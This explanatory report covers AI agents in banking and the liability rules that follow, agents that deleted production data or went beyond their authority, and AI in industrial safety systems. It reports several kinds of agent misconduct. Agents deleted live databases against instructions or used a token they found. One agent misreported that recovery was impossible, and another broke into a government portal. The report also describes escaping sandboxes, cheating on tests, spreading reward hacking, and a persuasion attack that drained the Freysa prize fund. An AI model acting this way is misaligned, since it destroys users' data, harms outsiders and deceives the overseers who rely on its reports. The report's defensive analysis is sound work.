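Some consumer AI agents can log in to a customer's bank account, pay bills and make purchases. A technology company builds the agent, the customer instructs it and a bank holds the money, whereas Knight Capital owned the faulty program, the controls and the money. In late 2026 large US banks began to block these agents or to make customers responsible for what the agents do. Card networks and technology companies have developed ways to give an agent authority over a single purchase instead of a whole account.

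### What the banks found

On 22 October 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts. Most of these agents had the customer's permission and password but not the bank's permission, since most banks require people to log in themselves. Some agents contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions.

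This is fairly weak evidence of harm. Mills relied on unnamed sources and described no case in which an agent moved money against a customer's wishes. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, and Reuters had not confirmed Mills's report, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). The banks' new rules are better documented. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) and *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, describe most of them.

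| Bank | Restriction or new term |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents; since 27 October, customers who let one in accept all losses |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable |
| Citi | Bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions; customers bear the loss even if an agent is hacked |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents |
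| Wells Fargo | Since 24 November, treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own |
| PNC | Restricts transfers and payments by agents it has not authorised |

Most banks still allow, or plan to allow, read-only access, so an agent can see a balance but cannot spend it. This restriction is an independent software limit if the bank's own software enforces it.

The Wells Fargo terms go furthest in making the customer responsible. Colliander reports that under the full terms, the bank has no duty to check whether an agent is acting within its authority, and the customer is liable even when the agent exceeds it. Customers must withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof that they did so and show it on request. The bank's reason is that customers can grant and withdraw access outside its systems, where it cannot see the change. The bank also reserves the right to block some agents, according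 to its summary of the terms, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026).

### Why a bank cannot recognise an agent's mistake

Suppose three customers' agents each submit a $900 payment to a bank. The first customer owes a plumber $900. The second asked the agent to pay a plumber $90, but the agent misread the bill. The third customer's agent followed a prompt injection in a forged bill. Each request reaches the bank with a valid login and a payee. The information that distinguishes the three is in each customer's conversation with the agent, which the bank never sees.

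PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same gap in shopping, where a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The customer's conversation with the agent may not show this either, because people tend to give agents a goal and leave the steps to them. For example, a customer who asks for "the best savings rate" has not clearly agreed to lock the money up for a year.

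Fraud detection helps only a little. A bank can stop a payment that looks unusual for the customer, but many mistaken payments look ordinary. Banks' controls are also designed on the assumption that a human is behind every session, as Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) points out. With better detection of agents, a bank could tell who sent a request, but not whether the customer wanted the payment.

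### A password or a signed permission

A customer who shares a password lets the agent do anything the customer can do online. A delegated payment credential gives the agent narrower authority. It is a signed digital permission that specifies how much the agent may spend, where, and until when.

| | Shared password | Delegated credential |
|---|---|---|
| Payees | Anyone the customer can pay | Named shops or types of shop |
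| Amount | The whole balance, up to the bank's own limits | A stated maximum |
| Time | Until the customer changes the password | Until a stated expiry |
| What the bank or network can see | A login that looks like the customer's | That an agent is involved, and which permission it is using |
| If a thief copies it | The thief has the customer's access | The thief has at most what remains of the permission |

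An agent with the password to an account holding $12,000 can lose most or all of it, while an agent with a credential limited to $100 can lose at most $100. The model is equally unreliable in both cases, but in the second, a software limit independent of the model caps the total loss, a safeguard that Knight lacked.

A separate account is a simpler way to get some of this protection. Robinhood, a US brokerage, launched accounts for trading by agents in May 2026. Each account keeps the agent's money apart from the customer's other funds, and has a hard spending limit and a button that stops the agent at once.

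### One purchase under Google's protocol

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with the backing of more than 60 companies. It is a set of shared message formats that lets agents, shops and payment companies exchange signed permissions, which it calls mandates. Suppose a customer asks an agent for running shoes under $100 and stays to approve the purchase. In the first version of the protocol, the purchase goes through these steps:

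1. The agent searches several shops and chooses a pair for $84.
2. The shop draws up a cart with the shoes, the price and the delivery terms, and signs it with the shop's own key. This commits the shop to the offer.
3. The customer's wallet provider supplies a token, a substitute for the card number, so the agent never handles the number itself.
4. The customer's phone shows the cart on a screen that the agent does not control. The customer confirms with a fingerprint or face scan, and a key held in the phone's secure hardware signs the cart and the payment details.
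5. The shop's payment processor sends the payment to the card network, with a record that an AI agent took part and that the customer was present.
6. The network checks that the token is valid. The bank that issued the card checks the available credit and looks for signs of fraud, then approves the payment, refuses it or asks the customer for further proof.

The agent can propose a purchase but cannot produce the customer's signature.

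The customer can also sign a permission in advance that lets the agent buy something while they are away, such as concert tickets when they go on sale. The permission can set conditions such as a price limit, a list of shops and an expiry time. A shop that is unsure whether an offer fits the request can ask the customer to come back and confirm.

Ordinary code can check whether a price is within a $100 limit or a permission has expired, but it cannot check whether shoes are "comfortable for long runs", and that part of the request still depends on the model. The wallet provider or the bank also has to record each use of a permission. Otherwise, an agent could present the same $100 permission ten times and spend $1,000, because each copy carries a valid signature.

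The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card transactions using tokens tied to each agent. In March 2026 an agent chose a shop and bought a book, in what Banco Santander called Europe's first live end-to-end payment of this kind. Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* (2026) reports that by July agents were making live purchases through Visa across Europe, with more than 30 card issuers taking part. Callsign sells fraud detection to banks, so it has a reason to stress how fast agent payments are spreading, but the purchases used real cards at real shops.

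### What a key in secure hardware proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The phone keeps the private key in a protected chip, which signs messages without releasing the key. Anyone with the matching public key can then run a check:

Verify(public key, message, signature) = true or false

A successful signature check shows that the private key signed exactly this message, so the check fails if somebody changes $84 to $840 after the customer signs. If the phone's maker vouches that the key was created inside the phone's chip and cannot leave it, the check also shows that the signature came from that phone. The chip can require a fingerprint before it signs.

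None of this shows that the customer wanted the purchase. The customer may have misread the cart or approved it out of habit, as Claude Code's users did with permission requests. The shoes may be a child's size, or the shop may be fraudulent but have its own valid key.

Attackers can also alter the screen on which a person approves a payment. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, although the staff who approved the transfer used hardware signing devices. The thieves had altered the web page where staff reviewed transfers, so the staff saw a routine transfer but signed one that gave the thieves control of the wallet. No AI agent was involved, but a customer approving an agent's purchase on a compromised screen would have the same problem. A signing device should therefore show the payee and amount on its own display, in terms its owner can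 understand.

Hardware gives even less protection when the agent is allowed to use the key without a person's approval. A thief cannot copy the key out of the chip, but anyone who controls the agent can use the chip to sign payments.

### Which payments can be reversed

The consequences of a mistaken payment depend heavily on the payment method.

| Method | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Card | The card's issuer can take the money back from the shop's bank, typically within 120 days, for fraud, missing goods or goods that do not match their description |
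| Ordinary US bank transfer (ACH) | The sender's side can request a reversal within five banking days for a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong payee, but it may fail if the money has gone |
| Instant payment | Final within seconds; the sender's bank can only ask for the money back |
| Cryptocurrency | Nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer; only the recipient can return the money |

Cards are the safest of these payment methods for an agent to use, but a customer has no general right to a refund when the agent orders the wrong thing and the shop delivers it as ordered. In that case, the shop's returns policy matters more than the card network's rules. Zelle, a US service for instant payments between bank customers, is a discouraging precedent for the faster payment methods. Fraudsters exploited its speed, and Digital Transactions describes years of disputes among banks, regulators and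 consumers over who was responsible.

A bank could make an agent's payments safer by holding the first payment to any new payee for a day, so the customer has time to cancel it. The delay would be too long for someone buying concert tickets, but it would cause little trouble for most invoices.

Agents that hold cryptocurrency have already lost money. AIXBT, an agent that posted market commentary on X, controlled its own wallet. In March 2025 an intruder got into its operators' dashboard and queued two fraudulent replies, and the agent transferred out 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Its maintainer said the intruder had not manipulated the model. Better training would therefore not have prevented the loss. A wallet that could pay only approved addresses, or only a small sum each day, would have prevented or limited it.

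Persuasion can also get an agent to send money. In November 2024 the operators of a game called Freysa instructed an agent never to release its prize fund and charged players to try to talk it into doing so. The 482nd message described the agent's function for sending money as one for receiving it. The agent then released the fund, and the player won about $47,000. This is a clear example of a model guardrail failing on an irreversible payment, though it was not an ordinary theft, because the operators wanted someone to win eventually.

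### Who bears the loss in the United States

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts. If a thief uses a lost or stolen bank card, the customer's loss is usually limited to $50 if they report it within two business days, but can be much higher after that. The limit applies only to unauthorised transfers. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

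The official commentary on the rule applies this to someone, such as a relative, who exceeds the authority the customer gave. The customer is fully liable until the bank receives notice. If an agent counts as such a person, the likely results are as follows:

| Event | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the password from the agent's developer and logs in | Unauthorised, so the bank bears most of the loss |
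| The agent pays $900 instead of $90 | The customer bears the loss |
| A forged bill makes the agent pay a fraudster | Unclear |
| The agent keeps paying after the customer has told the bank to stop it | Unauthorised from the time of the notice |

Colliander notes that no regulator or court has decided whether an AI agent fits this exception. A model is not a legal person, though the company that runs it is. But a ruling that an agent is merely the customer's tool might not help the customer who lost $810 to a misread bill, because the payment would then be the customer's own.

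The forged bill is a harder case because the customer gave the agent access but the fraudster caused the payment. A customer could argue that the fraudster initiated the payment, and a bank could answer that the fraudster never had access to the account.

Banks cannot settle these questions entirely through their terms. The law behind Regulation E does not let a contract waive a consumer's rights, and it makes the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both acknowledge that their terms apply only as far as the law allows. Citi's term about hacked agents may therefore have little effect where a thief has stolen a password. Wells Fargo's demand for proof of revocation is also questionable, because the exception in Regulation E ends when the customer notifies the bank.

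Businesses do not have this protection. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new Wells Fargo section also covers business banking. A company whose agent pays the wrong supplier would have to rely mostly on its bank contract and general commercial law.

### Who bears the loss in the EU and the UK

EU law, mainly the second Payment Services Directive, also separates authorised from unauthorised payments. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that someone used the customer's credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. UK law is similar, with a limit of £35 instead of €50.

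European rules also normally prevent an agent that has only a customer's password from transferring money to a new payee. For most online payments, the customer must prove their identity in two ways, and the approval must be tied to the specific amount and payee. The customer gets a request on their phone that shows both. Some payments are exempt, including many small ones and those to payees the customer has marked as trusted.

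Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to refund most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. This goes well beyond Regulation E, but the scheme is meant for people who were themselves deceived. It is unsettled whether it covers a customer who knew nothing about the payment and whose agent was deceived. A bank might also argue that the customer was grossly negligent in giving an agent the password, though that argument would be weaker if the bank had approved the agent.

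### The arguments over who should pay

Banks argue that they should not pay for instructions they cannot see. Bill Demchak, chief executive of PNC, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for accidents, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Holding developers responsible is reasonable for errors that originate in the model, but the banks' new terms mostly make the customer responsible.

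In the US dispute over access to bank data, technology companies have long argued that customers should be free to choose the software that uses their accounts, and that banks use security as a reason to shut out competitors. The banks do have a lot to lose. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could move the money to an account paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, that would raise the interest from $10 a year to at least $330. Albu reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, estimated that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

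The security concern is still valid, since an agent with a password is dangerous whatever the bank's motives. But regulators have reason to ask whether banks will accept outside agents that use limited credentials. Citi's new terms do not apply to its own agents, which suggests that the dispute is partly about who controls the agents.

Consumer groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have argued for years that payment companies should cover more fraud losses because they can prevent fraud better than individuals can. The argument is at least as strong for losses caused by agents, since a customer cannot inspect a model or test it thousands of times. But full refunds for every mistake would give customers little reason to set limits, and some would blame an agent for purchases they merely regretted.

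Albu reports that US regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, but officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable. California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

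Signed permissions would make some of these disputes easier to decide. If a customer signed for at most $100 and the payment system let $900 through, the companies running that system should pay, because comparing the two amounts would have stopped the payment. If the agent spent $84 on the wrong shoes, its developer had the best chance of preventing the mistake, but most customers would do better to return the shoes than to dispute such a small loss.

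## AI agents that deleted production data or exceeded their authority

A signed $100 permission limits what a payment agent can spend, whatever its instructions. Programmers often give coding agents much wider access and rely on instructions to prevent misuse. In July 2025 and April 2026, agents with such access deleted two companies' live databases. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system without authorisation. Several groups now measure how often agents break rules, and some of the newest models break them far less often than their predecessors did.

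### Two deleted databases

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English requests. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the live production database, which held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies (Dhaka Stream). Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which barred changes without his permission. The agent also had a standing instruction to show him all proposed changes first (SFist, 2025). It made up reports and user data, and told Lemkin that he could not recover the original data.

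The second company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. In April 2026 an agent (the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a login failed, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token (a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with one command. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and its backups.

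The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of bookings from the previous three months. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered everything, as Abdelwahab explains in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| | Replit | PocketOS |
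|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Make no changes during the freeze; show every proposed change first | Do a task in staging; run no destructive git commands unless the user asks |
| What the agent could do | Change and delete the live database | Anything in the company's Railway account, with the token it found |
| What was recoverable | The whole project, from Replit's backups, according to its chief executive | All the data, but only after more than 30 hours |
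| What the vendor changed | Separated test and live databases; made rollback safer | Delayed deletions through its programming interface by 48 hours, including deletions of backups |

The entry on Replit's changes comes from Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, which gives little detail. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and that a user can restore a project with one click. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. The agent's statement about recovery was therefore wrong, though Lemkin seems to have believed it at first. After such a deletion, it is safer for the owner to ask the hosting company what it can restore than to rely on the agent's answer.

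Both agents also generated explanations of their actions. Replit's included the statement that it had "panicked", and Crane presents Cursor's list of the rules it had broken as a written confession. A language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe what caused the action. The commands and the token's permissions are much better evidence of the cause.

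### Instructions and permissions

The rule that Cursor's agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, although its purpose clearly did. Crane could have added volumes to the rule, but the next accident might have involved something else that it did not mention.

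The agent also wrote in its explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is accurate, even an agent that faithfully followed its instructions could have made the same mistake about what the command would do. A token that worked only in staging would have made the guess harmless, because Railway would have rejected the request to delete the live volume.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a more limited token was available. Crane had created his to manage web addresses, and says that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. They are partly talking about different limits, since the tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted one that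 restricted what it could do there. A token created to manage the live system's web addresses could apparently still delete the live database, even if it were limited to the live environment.

Railway had already put a 48-hour delay on deletions made through its website, but the agent used an older programming interface that had no such delay and deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab recommends a newer connection for agents that offers only a fixed set of tools, but overstates its safety by writing that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and one with a general command line and a forgotten token can take another route.

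An AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed, according to a news report that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted in August 2026. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The user had not approved this, but the booking system accepted it.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A flaw in the portal let the agent run instructions on the server without an account or password, and it retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost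 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. It reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". The agent did leave a small test file on the server.

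The response was very slow:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw |
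| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia, including 29 days after its own team had documented the breach. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, because a missing database is hard to overlook. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A backup cannot make a copied file secret again, so the damage would have been permanent if the agent had copied patient records.

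The breach appears to have caused little direct harm, but it had considerable political consequences. Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. Three other government systems may also have been affected. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the case has strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

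OpenAI could have guarded against this breach by restricting which websites the agent could reach, and Services Australia could have done so by fixing the flaw. Each organisation controlled only one of these safeguards, and a website's owner cannot know what limits someone else has placed on an agent. Narrower tokens would not have prevented the breach, because the agent used no token.

### How often agents break rules in tests

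Anthropic tests its models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misused what they found much less often than earlier models did.

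*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers November results for three models, probably from the same test. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. PocketOS's agent did much the same thing when it used a token from an unrelated file.

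O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried three measures that a company can add when it uses a model: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, screening its actions with Anthropic's auto mode, and giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses. These measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%.

The security company Gray Swan launched a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December. Its cheating score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and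 did not report it.

The expected number of violations is the rate times the number of runs:

0.008 × 1,000 = 8

If the runs were independent, 1,000 of them would usually produce between 3 and 14 violations, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 3,000. At a violation rate of 62.8%, the expected number would be 628.

An average can hide a serious weakness. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. A company whose daily work resembled that scenario would see cheating far more often than 0.8% of the time.

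### Why test rates are not field rates

Testers build scenarios that tempt a model to break a rule, and most real tasks contain no such temptation. If one task in 50 does, and an agent gives in 0.8% of the time, the rate over all tasks is

1/50 × 0.008 = 0.00016

or about 1 in 6,250. The weak part of this calculation is the 1 in 50, because nobody has a good estimate of how often real work offers such temptations.

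Test results can also make a model look safer than it is. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. If it behaves better when it voices this suspicion, its 3.1% figure is too low for ordinary use. Some tests instead make a model look less safe than it is, because they switch off safeguards that customers would have.

In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards.

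Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own records and found no others as severe. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but in a vast number of them the model had no way to reach an outside system. Among the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged for signs of internet access, the rate would be about 1 in 2.3 million. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, and the rate among those tests was presumably far higher.

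In those four incidents, Anthropic's models had instructions stating that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. As with Lemkin's code freeze, the prompt described a limit that did not exist.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, which a language model sorted. About 17% describe destructive actions, and 121 reports, or 3.4%, describe severe harm. The collection shows that cases like PocketOS's are not isolated, but it can't show how often agents misbehave in actual use either. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the uneventful runs, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job.

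### Cheating that spreads, and models that check models

Adding a second model as a checker is a common answer to an unreliable first one. Its value depends on how often the two fail together:

chance an error gets through = chance the first model errs × chance the checker misses that error

Suppose a payment agent errs once in 100 payments, and a checker misses one in ten of these errors. One payment in 1,000 then goes wrong. But if both models misread the same kind of invoice, the checker might miss six errors in ten, and six payments in 1,000 would go wrong. Tests of the checker have to use errors that the payment agent actually makes, because random errors would not reveal the higher miss rate.

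Agents can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In many experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submitted code.

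| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Even with no example of cheating to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. An automatic check that accepts code it shouldn't can therefore encourage cheating even when no agent has cheated before.

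The AI reviewer's result is the most relevant to using one model to check another. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A model can therefore catch cheating by copies of itself, at least when the cheat is visible in the code. However, the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw it cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work would stop this.

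The experiments also show that treating agents as independent can be misleading. Agreement among ten agents that share a record is weak evidence that they are right, because an accepted cheat in that record can make all of them more likely to cheat. If each agent had a 4% chance of cheating, the chance that all ten would cheat would be 0.04¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion. If all ten have seen an accepted cheat and each has a 94% chance, it is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%.

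Warnings helped if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

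Agents did not always copy each other's cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions contained a cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. It is unknown whether agents handling payments or medical records would copy each other in the same way.

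When Anthropic searched its transcripts, Claude did the detailed review, which is an example of one model checking another. An earlier search, also by an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found these while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator, and one contained the fourth incident.

### Better guardrails and broad permissions

Model guardrails have improved greatly. Over 1,000 of Anthropic's scenarios, a fall from 39% to 3.1% would mean about 31 violations instead of 390. Someone choosing an agent today has good reason to prefer a model with a low violation rate and to add the low-effort measures that O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested.

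But progress is uneven. In simulations with its safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Growing use can also cancel out a lower violation rate. At a rate of 3.1%, an agent would produce 390 violations in about 12,600 runs, as many as the older model would produce in 1,000.

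An agent's permissions determine how much damage each violation can do. Suppose a coding agent does 50,000 tasks a year (200 a day for 250 working days) and sends a wrong deletion command in 1 task in 10,000, or about five times a year. If the agent holds an account-wide token and deletion is immediate, one command can stop the business. If deletion is delayed by 48 hours, the company loses only some time, provided somebody notices before then. Without the delay, even a model ten times more reliable would have about a 39% chance of deleting the database each year.

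Restricting an agent's permissions and keeping separate backups is a better first investment against deletions than a more obedient model, and usually a cheaper one. The later proposals for enforcing limits outside the model build on the same idea. But permissions can be set wrongly, as they were when a configuration error gave Anthropic's models internet access, and sandboxes have weaknesses their builders don't know about. Once an agent has found such a weakness, its own guardrails may be the only protection left for people outside the sandbox. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had both internet access and reduced safeguards, a combination OpenAI could have avoided.

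## AI in industrial control: the 2025 international guidance and safety instrumented systems

Engineers who design refineries and chemical plants assume that the control software will sometimes fail, so they add separate equipment to prevent accidents when it does. Companies have begun to add AI to operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The main international guidance on doing so is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies. The nine agencies represent seven countries. The harm a faulty AI controller can do depends largely on whether it can also access the protective equipment.

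### How a plant separates control from protection

Suppose a vessel holds a flammable liquid under pressure. A typical plant has four layers between an ordinary fault and a burst vessel:

1. The control system measures the pressure and keeps adjusting valves to hold it near a target.
2. If the pressure rises too far, an alarm sounds and an operator steps in.
3. If it keeps rising, a safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts off the supply to the vessel. It has its own pressure sensors, programmable controller and shutdown valve, as Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, illustrate.
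4. If that fails too, a spring-loaded relief valve opens, without any software.

The later layers are more disruptive, so plants try to solve a problem early. The safety consultancy Kenexis gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system can turn the flame down to a minimum until the flow recovers. If the SIS cuts off the fuel instead, staff must clear the furnace of gas and relight it, which can take a long time and spoil the product.

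Some hazards have no mechanical last layer. A relief valve protects against high pressure but not against a wrong mixture of chemicals. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main standards in this field, therefore advises designers to make the process itself safe where they reasonably can, and to add protective systems where they can't (IEC (2003), the edition of its process-plant standard used here unless another is named).

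### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for how rarely a safety function may fail. It applies to one function, such as closing a feed valve at a certain pressure, and covers the sensor, the controller and the valve together.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduces risk by a factor of | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
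| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

SIL 4 is rare in process plants. If an analysis calls for it, IEC tells designers to consider changing the process or adding another layer of protection instead.

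Engineers use the failure rates of a function's parts, and how often staff test them, to calculate whether the function meets the higher levels. Real emergencies are too rare to show this. By the rule of three, showing that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, and a plant may have one demand in ten years.

This works well for a valve that sticks or a sensor that burns out, but much less well for mistakes in design or software. The IEC accepts that many of those mistakes can be assessed only by judgement. When an AI model gives a wrong answer, nothing has worn out or broken, so its errors count as design mistakes. A supplier can't look up a neural network's failure rate as it would a valve's.

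### The independence rules

Two IEC standards are central here. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues (2023), in *ICT security and independence*, quote the conditions under which IEC 61508 lets engineers treat a control system and a safety system as independent:

- the chance that both fail at once is low enough for the level of safety required
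- they work in different ways and use different types of equipment
- they share no part or service, such as a power supply, whose failure could dangerously disable both
- they share no operating, maintenance or test procedures.

IEC 61511 is a little more flexible. An ordinary control system must be separate enough not to compromise the safety system, but the two may share a device if its failure could not compromise the safety system. Where a safety system also runs ordinary functions, under a note in the standard, someone who can reprogram those functions must not be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. This rule, from 2003, is also a good one for AI agents that write code.

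The standard also limits how much a company may rely on an ordinary control system. When the control system's failure could start an accident, analysts may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, which most companies round to once in ten years. When the control system acts as a layer of protection, analysts may credit it with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, however well it has performed.

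Under the 2016 edition, according to Ed Marszal, who runs Kenexis and sits on a committee that works on the standard, the same ordinary control system may account for at most two parts of any one accident sequence: either the fault that starts it and one layer of protection, or two layers of protection. His calculations suggest that two layers sharing only a central processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but that adding a third cannot raise this to 1,000, because a failure of the shared processor can disable all three.

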